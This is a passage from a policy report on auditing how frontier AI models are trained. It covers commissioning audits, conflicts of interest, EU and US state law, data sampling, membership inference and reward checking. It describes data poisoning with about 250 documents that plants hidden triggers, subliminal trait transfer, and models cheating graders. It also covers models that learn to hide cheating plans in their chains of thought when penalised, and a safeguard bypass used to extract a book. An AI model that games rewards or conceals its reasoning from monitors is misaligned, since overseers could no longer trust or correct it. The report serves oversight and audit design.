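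### Choices for whoever commissions an audit

A developer, regulator, insurer or large customer might commission an audit, and each would face the seven design questions in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the example model's reinforcement learning rewarded dishonesty.

The regulator first has to set the audit's scope. The paper recommends covering at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls on those agents, and the model's alignment throughout its lifecycle, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. This list reflects the paper's focus on developers' internal use of AI, so the regulator would need to add the practice tasks, the graders and the relevant data. A narrow scope lets auditors go deeper, but they may miss problems just outside it, so it helps to let them follow leads beyond the scope.

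The regulator then chooses among technical systems, people and documents as sources of information. The paper recommends giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work and, rightly, making the developer explain any refusal. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI decides on each further request, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

An assessment can last for a fixed period, for as long as the auditor needs, or continuously. The paper favours continuous assessment, with visits of flexible length as a temporary substitute. The case for continuous assessment is strong for training, because a stage can be short. The K2 Team's reinforcement learning took only 4.7 days, so a six-week visit at the wrong time could miss it entirely.

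An audit can take place when the developer chooses, at regular intervals, without warning, or after particular events. The regulator might require one when reinforcement learning starts, for example, or when the developer introduces a new grader. An unannounced visit is better for finding out whether staff keep honest records, because they have no time to tidy them up. It is less useful for a complicated technical test, which takes days to set up.

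The parties should agree on terms for access rights, handling of secrets, and the auditor's independence and legal protection before the work starts. If they wait until a dispute arises, the developer will have the stronger position because it controls the building and the computers.

The public could be told nothing about a review, told only that it took place, or given a summary or a detailed report. The paper recommends publishing detailed reports at least every quarter and letting the developer remove only sensitive information. It also mentions that developers could have a right to withdraw before findings become public. A regulator should refuse such a clause, because if companies used it whenever the results were bad, the published reports would make the industry look safer than it is.

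The regulator also has to decide whom auditors should tell about a serious problem. The paper suggests telling a named senior employee first, then the board or another oversight body, and a government body if these fail. When a regulator commissions the audit, the auditor should be able to report to it directly, since it makes little sense to leave government until last.

### Payment and conflicts of interest

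An auditor who depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI is covering the cost of computing, devices and office space. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum proposes a ban on payments that depend on the findings and on other significant business between evaluator and developer. It also asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

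Auditors who work without a fee can still depend on the AI industry in other ways. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that members of the AI Evaluator Forum have substantial ties to the industry through billionaires, their foundations, and people who move between the two. An evaluator may also soften a report to be invited back. If all large developers paid a fee into a public fund and a public body chose the auditors, that would address both problems better than unpaid work does.

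Bak-Coleman mainly criticizes AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations. Its checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff are working for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but none about recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, and METR could still correctly answer "no". By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

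Goodfire raises a different problem because a rival of the company it assesses has invested in it. Anthropic invested in April 2025, and Goodfire became an assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake, if Anthropic still holds it, but would not automatically rule out the work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work for OpenAI, which seems fair since the main readers of its work are OpenAI's own researchers.

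Requiring evaluators to declare any jobs or consulting work they have had in the past four years or are now negotiating would easily close the employment gap in AEF-1. Excluding everyone with such ties would rule out many qualified evaluators, because many of the people who can interpret a frontier training log learned to do so at a frontier developer. It seems better to bar people who are negotiating a job with the company under review, and to let former employees take part if they declare their history and do not review their own past work.

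### Scarce skills and confidential information

Few organisations have the necessary skills, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that they may have to take staff from other evaluations and research. Permanent teams of six at five developers would need 30 people, almost as many as the 36 in the EU's evaluation unit in July 2026. No single team is likely to cover data, graders, security and interpretability equally well, so whoever commissions an audit may have to hire several.

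Developers worry most about their secrets. An evaluator working in the office may overhear plans for the next model or pick up engineering tricks that no document records. The usual precautions are company-owned devices, supervised rooms, logs of what the evaluator opens, and a check of any notes before the evaluator takes them out of the building. The paper also suggests cooling-off periods before evaluators can join a competitor. If this restriction is strict enough, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a rival immediately.

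Courts can also force the release of confidential findings. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer might respond by avoiding voluntary audits or asking auditors to write less down. Legal protection can reduce this problem, but compulsory audits would reduce it more, because careful companies would no longer be the only ones producing potentially damaging documents.

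Some audits can be done without exposing secrets to any person. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot involving the audit institute AVERI, in which the parties ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a secure enclave, an isolated computing environment. Both sides had to approve everything before it ran, and they agreed in advance who would receive the result. The computing overhead was under 5 per cent. However, some of Google's proprietary code stayed in the system without full inspection, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on whether the enclave was genuine. Such a system suits a precise question agreed beforehand, such as whether the training data contains documents from a banned list, but it doesn't let auditors ask an engineer about a surprising answer.

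### Inspectors in banks and nuclear plants

Other industries have had outsiders on their premises for decades, often under firmer rules than anything AI developers have signed. US nuclear regulations, for example, in effect already require plant operators to provide what Altman promised. An operator must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors free office space if asked. A resident inspector, who is based at the plant, gets the same immediate access as regular employees after the normal identity and safety checks. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived.

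Bank inspections have more formal limits. The European Central Bank sets the scope, timetable and resources of an on-site inspection beforehand. The bank must provide a lockable office, and inspectors can read the relevant systems but not change them. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from an institution they supervised. These rules could be applied to AI with few changes.

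International nuclear inspections are closer to OpenAI's pilots. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency go to agreed points in declared facilities, and the inspected state must consent to each inspector and can send someone to accompany them. These concessions exist because sovereign states had to agree to the inspections. A government regulating a company on its own territory doesn't need to make them.

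The comparison has two limits. A nuclear inspector works from detailed safety requirements, while an AI auditor often has to decide what counts as a problem. Bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential, which is tolerable because they work for an authority that can order changes. Apollo and Transluce can't order OpenAI to do anything, so their right to publish matters much more. Both bank and nuclear inspectors can grow too close to the staff they see every day, and rotating inspectors regularly is the obvious precaution.

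### Legal powers in the EU, and the audit duty in Illinois

Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act already give the EU legal powers to obtain access. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over the documentation that the Act makes it keep, and any further information needed to assess whether it complies. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of its request. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the developer. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work.

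Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model itself. It may do so when the information from an Article 91 request is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can demand access to the model through an online interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can fine a developer that refuses.

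These powers could support a serious audit of training. For the example model, the Commission could request the data list and the grader code under Article 91, then appoint experts to test the model under Article 92. Neither article mentions staff interviews or inspectors based at the developer's offices. The wording of Article 92 could cover access to checkpoints and internal tools, but a developer could dispute its scope. The requirement for a reason also makes the power better suited to investigating a suspected fault than to monitoring a training run from start to finish.

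From January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's section on risk plans. The law also requires them to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Because the company hires the auditor, it can choose one that is easy to work with. The audit covers compliance with the law, not whether the training was safe in general. If a company's risk plan never mentions its graders, an auditor could find full compliance without examining any of them. The example model would not trigger an audit because it is below the law's threshold.

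California is trying to improve the supply of auditors. De Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* reports that new legislation creates a framework for certifying independent AI auditors, with a full registry due to operate by 1 January 2029. The legislation does not require any model to be audited. A registry could help those commissioning audits find competent people, and the state could penalize bad work by removing auditors from it. But certification can also lend authority to weak audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly built system could overlook the most consequential risks or do more to protect AI companies than people. Even a certified auditor would know little about a model's training if given access only to the finished model.

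### California's AB 1

California may soon go much further. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. The bill would strengthen SB 53, though the legislature may still amend or reject it. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that it would extend the rules to more companies and to the development of models.

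Mowshowitz reports in *RTFB* (2026) that AB 1 would lower the computation threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The example model, at 2.4 × 10²⁵, would then fall under California's law for the first time. The strictest duties would apply to large frontier developers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes these as companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This definition would cover a well-funded laboratory with no customers, which SB 53's revenue test does not. The example model's main run costs about $27 million, so its developer would count as large only if it also spent heavily on other frontier research.

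The bill would require large developers to accept embedded evaluators assigned by the state. This is its most important change for auditing, because a company could no longer choose its own assessor. The state would also have to find evaluators with no serious conflicts of interest, and it would need several for each developer if the work is to be continuous. If the bill took effect before 2029, the state might have to choose evaluators before its registry of certified auditors was fully operating.

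All frontier developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk both before using them internally and before releasing them. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that these assessments would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops more capable AI. An evaluator would then have a formal assessment to check before a model began writing the company's code or training its successor. But the assessment would come after much of the training, so the evaluator would need earlier access to see how the developer had rewarded the model.

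The bill would also expand the incidents companies must report to include the kind of loss of control seen in the summer of 2026. Developers would have to report to the government within 24 hours, instead of SB 53's usual 15 days, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill would strengthen whistleblower protections, which matters for auditors too, since an employee who can safely speak to the state can tell it where to look. The California Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to disclose information about an incident or suspend training.

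The campaign groups Secure AI Project and Encode AI and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, are sponsoring the bill. Mowshowitz strongly endorses it because he expects legislators to fix its technical problems, and he thinks it will pass in a similar form. He anticipates the objection that such rules favour the largest companies, and replies that those companies would bear the main restrictions. He is right about the direct costs, and the $100 million spending test would also exempt small developers from having embedded evaluators.

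A companion bill, SB 27, would require developers to publish a monthly breakdown of the computing resources they devote to reducing risks, to research and development, and to serving customers, and to have an independent auditor verify the figures. The auditor would need records from the data centre, so access to the model alone would not be enough.

Federal law could still block much of this. Members of both parties in Congress have circulated a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody has introduced the bill yet. If it passed as written, it could conflict with AB 1's provisions on testing and controlling development, and California's evaluators might lose their legal right to enter before they started work.

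## Checking the training data

An auditor with access to a developer has to decide what to look for in a dataset far too large to read. Auditors usually start with the documentation that the law already requires. The EU and California require developers to publish a description of their training data, while China has a standard for testing the data itself.

### Public summaries in the EU and California

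Every developer of a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training content, including the data for post-training. Open models are not exempt. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form. On it, the developer must:

- choose one of three size bands for text, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens;
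- name each "large" public dataset, meaning one that exceeds 3 per cent of all the public data it used of that type;
- list the top 10 per cent of the website domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content;
- state whether it used licensed data, its own users' data or material generated by AI models;
- describe how it respected website owners' objections to data mining and how it removed illegal content.

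Small datasets can easily go unnoticed. Suppose the example model's public datasets total 10 trillion tokens, and one of them consists of the 2 million documents with medical details. At 1,000 tokens each, these documents total 2 billion tokens. The developer has to name a dataset only if it exceeds 300 billion tokens, so the developer could cover this one in a general description of its smaller datasets.

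The Commission kept the categories broad to protect trade secrets. Developers do not have to disclose their exact data mix, and for commercially licensed data they only have to say that they have licences and for which media. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether the developer used a particular work. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell copyright holders on request whether they scraped a domain that isn't on the list.

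California's AB 2013 has required similar documentation since January 2026. The amended text in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025) lists twelve items, including the datasets' sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, the collection dates, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. A developer can answer several with one word. The law firm Davis+Gilbert notes that the act has no specific enforcement mechanism or penalty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published their documentation anyway, while xAI has challenged the law in court, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

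*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that data transparency laws often don't require the disclosures needed to meet their own goals. Consumers can learn from a general description of the training data that a model was trained on personal data, but verifying anything more specific requires some form of access to the data.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act also regulates data quality, but only for high-risk systems. Their training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* reviews existing tests for such requirements. For a system like MoGIA-MetCare, an auditor could count the women in the training records, or ask two doctors to label the same cases and see how often they agree. Researchers have not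 settled how much disagreement would make the system unsafe. These tests also suit tables of patient records better than large collections of web pages.

### How developers have filled in the EU form

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports on a search for such summaries in January 2026. The search found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It found four from smaller developers, plus a Microsoft document with a similar structure. Microsoft answered one question about data sources by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

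Many more summaries have appeared since. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running count by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that still seem to need one. The 46 include GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in, although OpenAI may not need to publish a separate summary if it built Sol on a model that already has one.

The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. Small open projects do best, and the French developer Pleias has an A+ in both for one of its summaries. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ and a D+, Google's Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. The most serious finding in AI Accountability Lab's August review, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), was that no developer had identified the specific websites it crawled, although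 the form requires a list. Most had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version. The archive's contents change with each update, so an auditor who doesn't know the version can't look up which pages the developer downloaded.

These grades measure how well a developer has filled in the form, not whether the answers are true. Bria AI, which makes image models, scored well partly because it reported using only licensed data, which requires little disclosure. A developer that falsely claimed the same could also score well.

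The AI Office sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies, according to MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered copyright as well as security. Mätzler adds that the office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These channels could be more useful than the form for establishing some facts. Questioning a model can't establish whether people consented to the use of their data or what the workers who labelled it earned, so Shen and colleagues think the push to verify such claims may have to come from consumers, data workers and suppliers.

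### China's sampling test

China's current standard for generative AI services, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It has a far more concrete procedure than either Western law. Its purpose is partly censorship. Developers must limit 29 categories of "illegal and unhealthy" content, including inciting subversion of state power as well as discrimination, copyright infringement and breaches of privacy. Another country could use the same sampling method with a different list.

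The developer does the first three steps and an assessor the fourth.

1. Before collecting anything from a source, such as a website, a data supplier or a ready-made dataset, the developer checks a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or unhealthy, it must not collect from that source.
2. After collection, it samples each source again. A source above 5 per cent must stay out of the training data.
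3. It filters all the remaining data, using keywords, classifiers or human checks.
4. The assessor reviews the records and draws fresh samples, as shown below.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the source checks | 10% of records | No source above 5% collected or used |
| Content, by hand | 4,000 items of each data type | 96% acceptable |
| Content, by software | 10% of each data type | 98% acceptable |
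| Licences for open datasets | 10% of datasets | All in order |
| Collection records for data the developer gathered itself | 1,000 items | All present |
| Owners' refusals to allow collection | 100 of the developer's own items | No violations |
| Contracts and proof of origin for purchased data | 10% of transactions | All present |
| Users' permission for their input | 10% of the data or 1,000 items | All present |
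| Personal information anywhere in the data | 4,000 items | Consent or another legal ground for every item |

For the example model, the hand check would take one person about 17 working days at two minutes per document. The software would have to scan 2 billion documents, either with classifiers or by searching for words from a library of at least 10,000 terms that the developer updates weekly.

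If every source contained the permitted 5 per cent of bad material, the whole collection would be only 95 per cent acceptable and would probably fail the hand check. The developer would therefore have to remove some of that material in the third step.

The 5 per cent limits are requirements, but the sample sizes and pass rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". The introduction to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), an English translation of the standard, questions how far China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete fiercely. The rule on personal information looks especially hard to meet. If one document in 1,000 contained personal details without a legal ground, a sample of 4,000 would have a more than 98 per cent chance of including at least one such document.

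### Getting the source list and checking the rights

An auditor of the example model would first ask for the developer's internal list of sources, which should be much fuller than the published summary. The list needs to give each source's name, version and collection dates, the filters applied to it, and the number of documents and tokens left after filtering. The totals should come to 20 billion documents and 20 trillion tokens. If the listed sources supply only 18 billion documents, the developer has to explain the other 2 billion.

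Shen and colleagues distinguish two ways a data disclosure can be wrong. The developer may not have used everything it listed, or it may have used data it didn't list. Omissions are much harder to find because an outsider doesn't know what to test for. Proving that the list matches the data used requires evidence from the training run itself.

China's companion standard on pre-training and fine-tuning data would make the list easier to audit. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, developers must label every sample with details such as its web address, dataset or supplier. An auditor could then trace any suspicious document to its source.

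The auditor next checks rights and consent. The documents themselves rarely settle these questions, so the auditor has to compare them with licences, contracts, consent records and the instructions websites had posted for crawlers at the time of collection. A contract with a data supplier proves only that the supplier made promises. The Chinese standard sensibly bars developers from using purchased data if the supplier can't provide commitments and supporting material on its origin, quality and safety.

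### Reading a sample

Random samples are good at measuring common problems. If 96 per cent of a sample of *n* documents is acceptable, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is

1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 / *n*).

For a sample of 4,000 documents, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, so if 96 per cent of the sample is acceptable, the rate for the whole collection is probably between 95.4 and 96.6 per cent. The margin is almost the same whether the collection has 20 million documents or 20 billion. China's sample is therefore large enough for its purpose. A collection that is really 95 per cent acceptable would pass the hand check only about once in 500 attempts.

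A pass rate of 96 per cent would still allow 800 million bad documents in the example model's data. A sample that measures the average well can also be nearly useless for finding rare documents. If a share *p* of the collection is harmful, the chance that a random sample of *n* documents includes at least one harmful document is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Harmful documents among 20 billion | Chance that a sample of 4,000 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
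|---|---|---|
| 800 million | Almost 100% | 74 |
| 2 million | 33% | 30,000 |
| 250 | 0.005% | 240 million |

The attack in the last row is realistic. A 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden trigger in every model tested, regardless of how much other data the model had learned from. The largest of those models had 13 billion parameters, so the number needed for a model with 200 billion is less certain. Reading 240 million documents at two minutes each would take about 4,000 working years, and a reader might still not recognise a malicious one.

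Auditors are more likely to find problems if they sample each source separately. If the 2 million medical documents all came from one patients' forum, reading 100 pages from that forum would probably reveal the problem, while a sample of the whole collection would miss it two times out of three. The Chinese standard rightly sets a limit for each source. Separate sampling helps much less against an attacker who spreads 250 documents across ordinary websites.

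### Searching the whole collection

Software can scan all the training data, which avoids the problem of sample size. It works best when the auditor knows exactly what to look for. Given a list of pirated books or questions from a safety test, a search program can find every exact copy in the data. Paraphrases and translations are harder to catch, and the auditor has to decide how close a match must be to count.

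A classifier can look for harmful material that isn't on any list, but when that material is rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct flags. Suppose a classifier recognises 99 per cent of malicious documents and wrongly flags one harmless document in 1,000. It would flag about 248 of the 250 malicious documents in the example collection, along with 20 million harmless ones. A developer could delete everything flagged and lose only 0.1 per cent of its data, but an auditor who wants to know whether an attack took place would have to find the 248 among the 20 million.

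China's software check would not solve this either. A random tenth of the collection would contain about 25 of the malicious documents, and the software might flag them all. But the required pass rate is 98 per cent, so the developer could have 40 million flagged documents in that tenth and still pass. Pass rates are unsuitable for documents that can do damage in tiny numbers. To find those, an auditor should check who could have inserted text into each source and search for unusual phrases that recur on unrelated sites.

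### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

A reviewer who read every document perfectly could still approve a dataset that changes a model for the worse. Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a model to love owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything that didn't fit the required format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The original model named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time, while the fine-tuned copy did so more than 60 per cent of the time.

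They repeated the experiment with a more dangerous trait. The model that wrote the numbers had learned to write insecure code, which also made it give malicious answers on other subjects. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A copy trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to almost 10 per cent of a set of neutral questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for copies trained on numbers from ordinary models. Other AI models that inspected the data could not reliably detect the trait.

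The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different starting points. Cloud and colleagues offer a partial mathematical explanation. Let Δ_T be the small change in parameters that gave the first model its trait, and Δ_S the change in the second model after one small training step on the first model's output. If both began with the same parameters, then

Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0.

Whatever the text is about, learning to imitate the first model can't push the second away from it and will usually pull it closer. The trait comes from slight patterns across thousands of examples, so there may be no single document that a reviewer should have rejected.

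This matters because developers such as the K2 Team now use synthetic data on a large scale. A new model in pre-training normally starts from fresh random parameters, so it should be fairly safe from this effect. The risk is greater in post-training, when a developer may fine-tune one version of a model on the output of another. The experiments used data from one model at a time, and the effect may be weaker in a mixture.

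For synthetic data, an auditor needs the history of each dataset more than a sample of its contents. The history should identify the exact model that generated the data and the model it was built from, and record the generating model's instructions and safety test results. If that model later turns out to be faulty, the auditor can then find every dataset it generated. The EU form requires developers to name the generating model if it is on the market, but requires only general information about their private models. China's companion standard is better here because it requires the model version and date for AI-generated fine-tuning samples.

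### Testing the model for traces of a text

The last step is to compare the source list with what the model appears to have memorised. If the model can reproduce a long passage from a book that is missing from the list, the developer needs to explain how the model learned it. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered almost 96 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. They recovered only 4 per cent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue.

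A result like the first is strong evidence that the book was in the training data, but not that the developer chose to include it, since the text could have come from an illegal copy on one of millions of crawled websites. The low figure for GPT-4.1 proves very little. Shen and colleagues stress that models can learn from a document without reproducing it, and that even determined attempts to extract training data recover only some of it.

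Membership inference uses a model's predictions to estimate whether a particular text was in its training data. Models tend to predict text more accurately if they were trained on it, so an unusually low error on a passage may mean that the passage was in the training data. The error may also be low because the passage is easy to predict, as a standard legal notice would be.

Duan and colleagues, in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), found that most tests barely beat random guessing on large language models. One reason is that these models are usually trained on each document only once or a few times, among a vast number of others. Earlier successes often came from flawed comparisons, in which the texts left out of training were newer than those used, so a test could tell them apart by date.

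Hayes and colleagues tried a much more powerful method in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained many reference models, some with a given text and some without it, to learn what difference the text made. On models of up to 1 billion parameters, the test scored below 0.7 in realistic conditions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one text the model had learned from and one it hadn't, the test would mix them up more than three times in ten. Building reference models for a system with 200 billion parameters would also cost far too much for any audit.

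False alarms matter most when few of the suspect texts were used in training. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 articles, 100 of which were in the training data, with a test that catches 10 per cent of used articles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would flag 10 used articles and 99 unused ones, so about nine out of ten accusations would be false. Zhang and colleagues raise another objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024). To know a test's false alarm rate, an auditor needs comparable texts that the developer certainly did not use, and these rarely exist.

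Owners can get around this by planning ahead. A newspaper could generate 1,000 random strings, hide one in its web pages and keep the other 999 secret. If a model later assigns the published string the highest probability of the 1,000, the odds of that happening by chance are one in 1,000. Zhang and colleagues consider such planted strings sound evidence. But the strings can't help with text already online, and a developer's filters may delete them.

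Tests on the model alone can therefore expose some omissions from a source list, but they can't confirm that the list is complete. Checking is far easier for an auditor with access to the data, who can search it for a particular document. Lawmakers could give copyright holders and patients some of this ability by turning the Commission's voluntary request procedure into a compulsory lookup service. A developer would search its stored training data for a web address or passage and answer yes or no, and an auditor would repeat a random sample of the searches.

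## Checking the rewards and feedback that shape behaviour

During reinforcement learning, a model learns mostly from material it generates itself. The developer supplies only the tasks and the grader that scores the model's attempts. The example model's 200 million practice attempts don't exist until this stage is under way, so no list of data sources could include them, and an auditor who has checked every document in the training collection still hasn't seen them.

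The training tasks alone don't show what a model will learn. Suppose two developers give identical models the same 10,000 programming problems. One uses a grader that checks only whether a program passes its tests. The other's grader also gives zero to any program that simply prints the expected answers. The first developer's model may learn to cheat, even though both models trained on the same problems.

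An audit of the rewards can follow these steps:

1. List every source of reward, with its weight.
2. Read the graders' code and instructions.
3. Read a sample of scored episodes, including the highest-scoring. An episode is one attempt at a task, with the model's reasoning, actions and answer.
4. Look for rewards that the model earned by cheating.
5. Establish whether the graders could see the model's written reasoning.
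6. Run the same tests on checkpoints from different points in training.
7. Get signed statements from the responsible staff on anything the records can't settle.

### Listing the rewards and reading the graders

Developers usually combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions rewards for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and that users like.

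The weights matter as much as the list. Suppose a developer calculates the total reward as

*R* = (1 − *w*) × *Q* + *w* × *U*,

where *Q* is a score for quality, *U* is a score for user approval and *w* is the weight on approval. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. At *w* = 0.3 the honest answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69. At *w* = 0.4 the flattering one wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The developer has reversed what the model learns without changing a document, a task or a grader's instructions.

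Even such a narrow margin can have a large effect. The K2 Team's formula divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so if these were the only two attempts at a question, the winner would get a weight of +1 and the loser −1, however close their scores were. The auditor therefore needs the exact weights and the date of every change to them.

The auditor can judge the graders' instructions by comparing them with a published model specification. Interconnects argues that such documents are specific enough to guide an audit and still readable by people without technical training. If a specification discourages flattery but no grader penalises it, the auditor can find that gap without reading any of the model's answers.

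### Reading the highest-scoring attempts

A random sample of all attempts is a poor way to find cheating. Suppose the example model cheated in 200,000 of its 200 million attempts, or one in 1,000. A random sample of 50 would include a cheat only 5 per cent of the time. But if all the cheats are among the 2 million highest-scoring attempts, they make up a tenth of that group, and a random sample of 50 from it would include at least one cheat more than 99 per cent of the time.

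Many graders give only a pass or a fail, so the auditor can't pick out a few top-scoring attempts. The auditor can instead look for tasks that the model passed once and otherwise failed. Under the K2 Team's formula, a single success among 16 attempts gets a weight of +3.87, so it strongly influences the model. The model may have solved a hard problem or found the file with the answers. To tell which, the auditor can run the solution against new tests and check which files the model opened.

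METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much credit a model could get for cheating that a grader misses. METR measures the length of a software task by how long a person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For this model, METR (2026) estimated about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, though it considers neither figure a robust measurement. In training, a grader that checks only the final result would reward the cheating, and the model would learn to repeat it.

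### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

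The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thought the user ratings had probably amplified the problem, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

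OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem for different reasons. The automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI partly judged the model by the kind of feedback it had used to train the model.

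Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the update anyway because the trial had gone well, and later called this the wrong decision.

An auditor could have caught the problem earlier, while listing the rewards. The list would have included the new signal, and the auditor could have asked what limited its influence. The auditor could then have read the answers that scored highest on user approval, where flattery should have been easy to see, and tested the rewards in combination, since the separate tests looked fine. This is easier to say with hindsight, but OpenAI's staff had already discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o, and the company's Model Spec explicitly discouraged flattery.

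An annual audit could easily have missed this update, because OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. A short review whenever a developer adds a reward or changes a reward's weight would be more useful.

### Whether graders saw the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that models often state plans to cheat in this reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and that a second model can read it and flag the misconduct. It also warned that strongly penalising bad reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. A developer that wants to use the reasoning as evidence should therefore not show it to the graders.

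Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally graded models' chains of thought (CoT) during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two technical errors at Anthropic. The company disclosed the smaller one in the system card (the report on a model's testing at release) for Claude Opus 4.6, and the larger one in a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI published an account of its own error, which Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines.

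The table gives the share of episodes in which graders could see the reasoning, and the sample an auditor would have needed to notice.

| Models | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 random episodes include one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% | Almost 100% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
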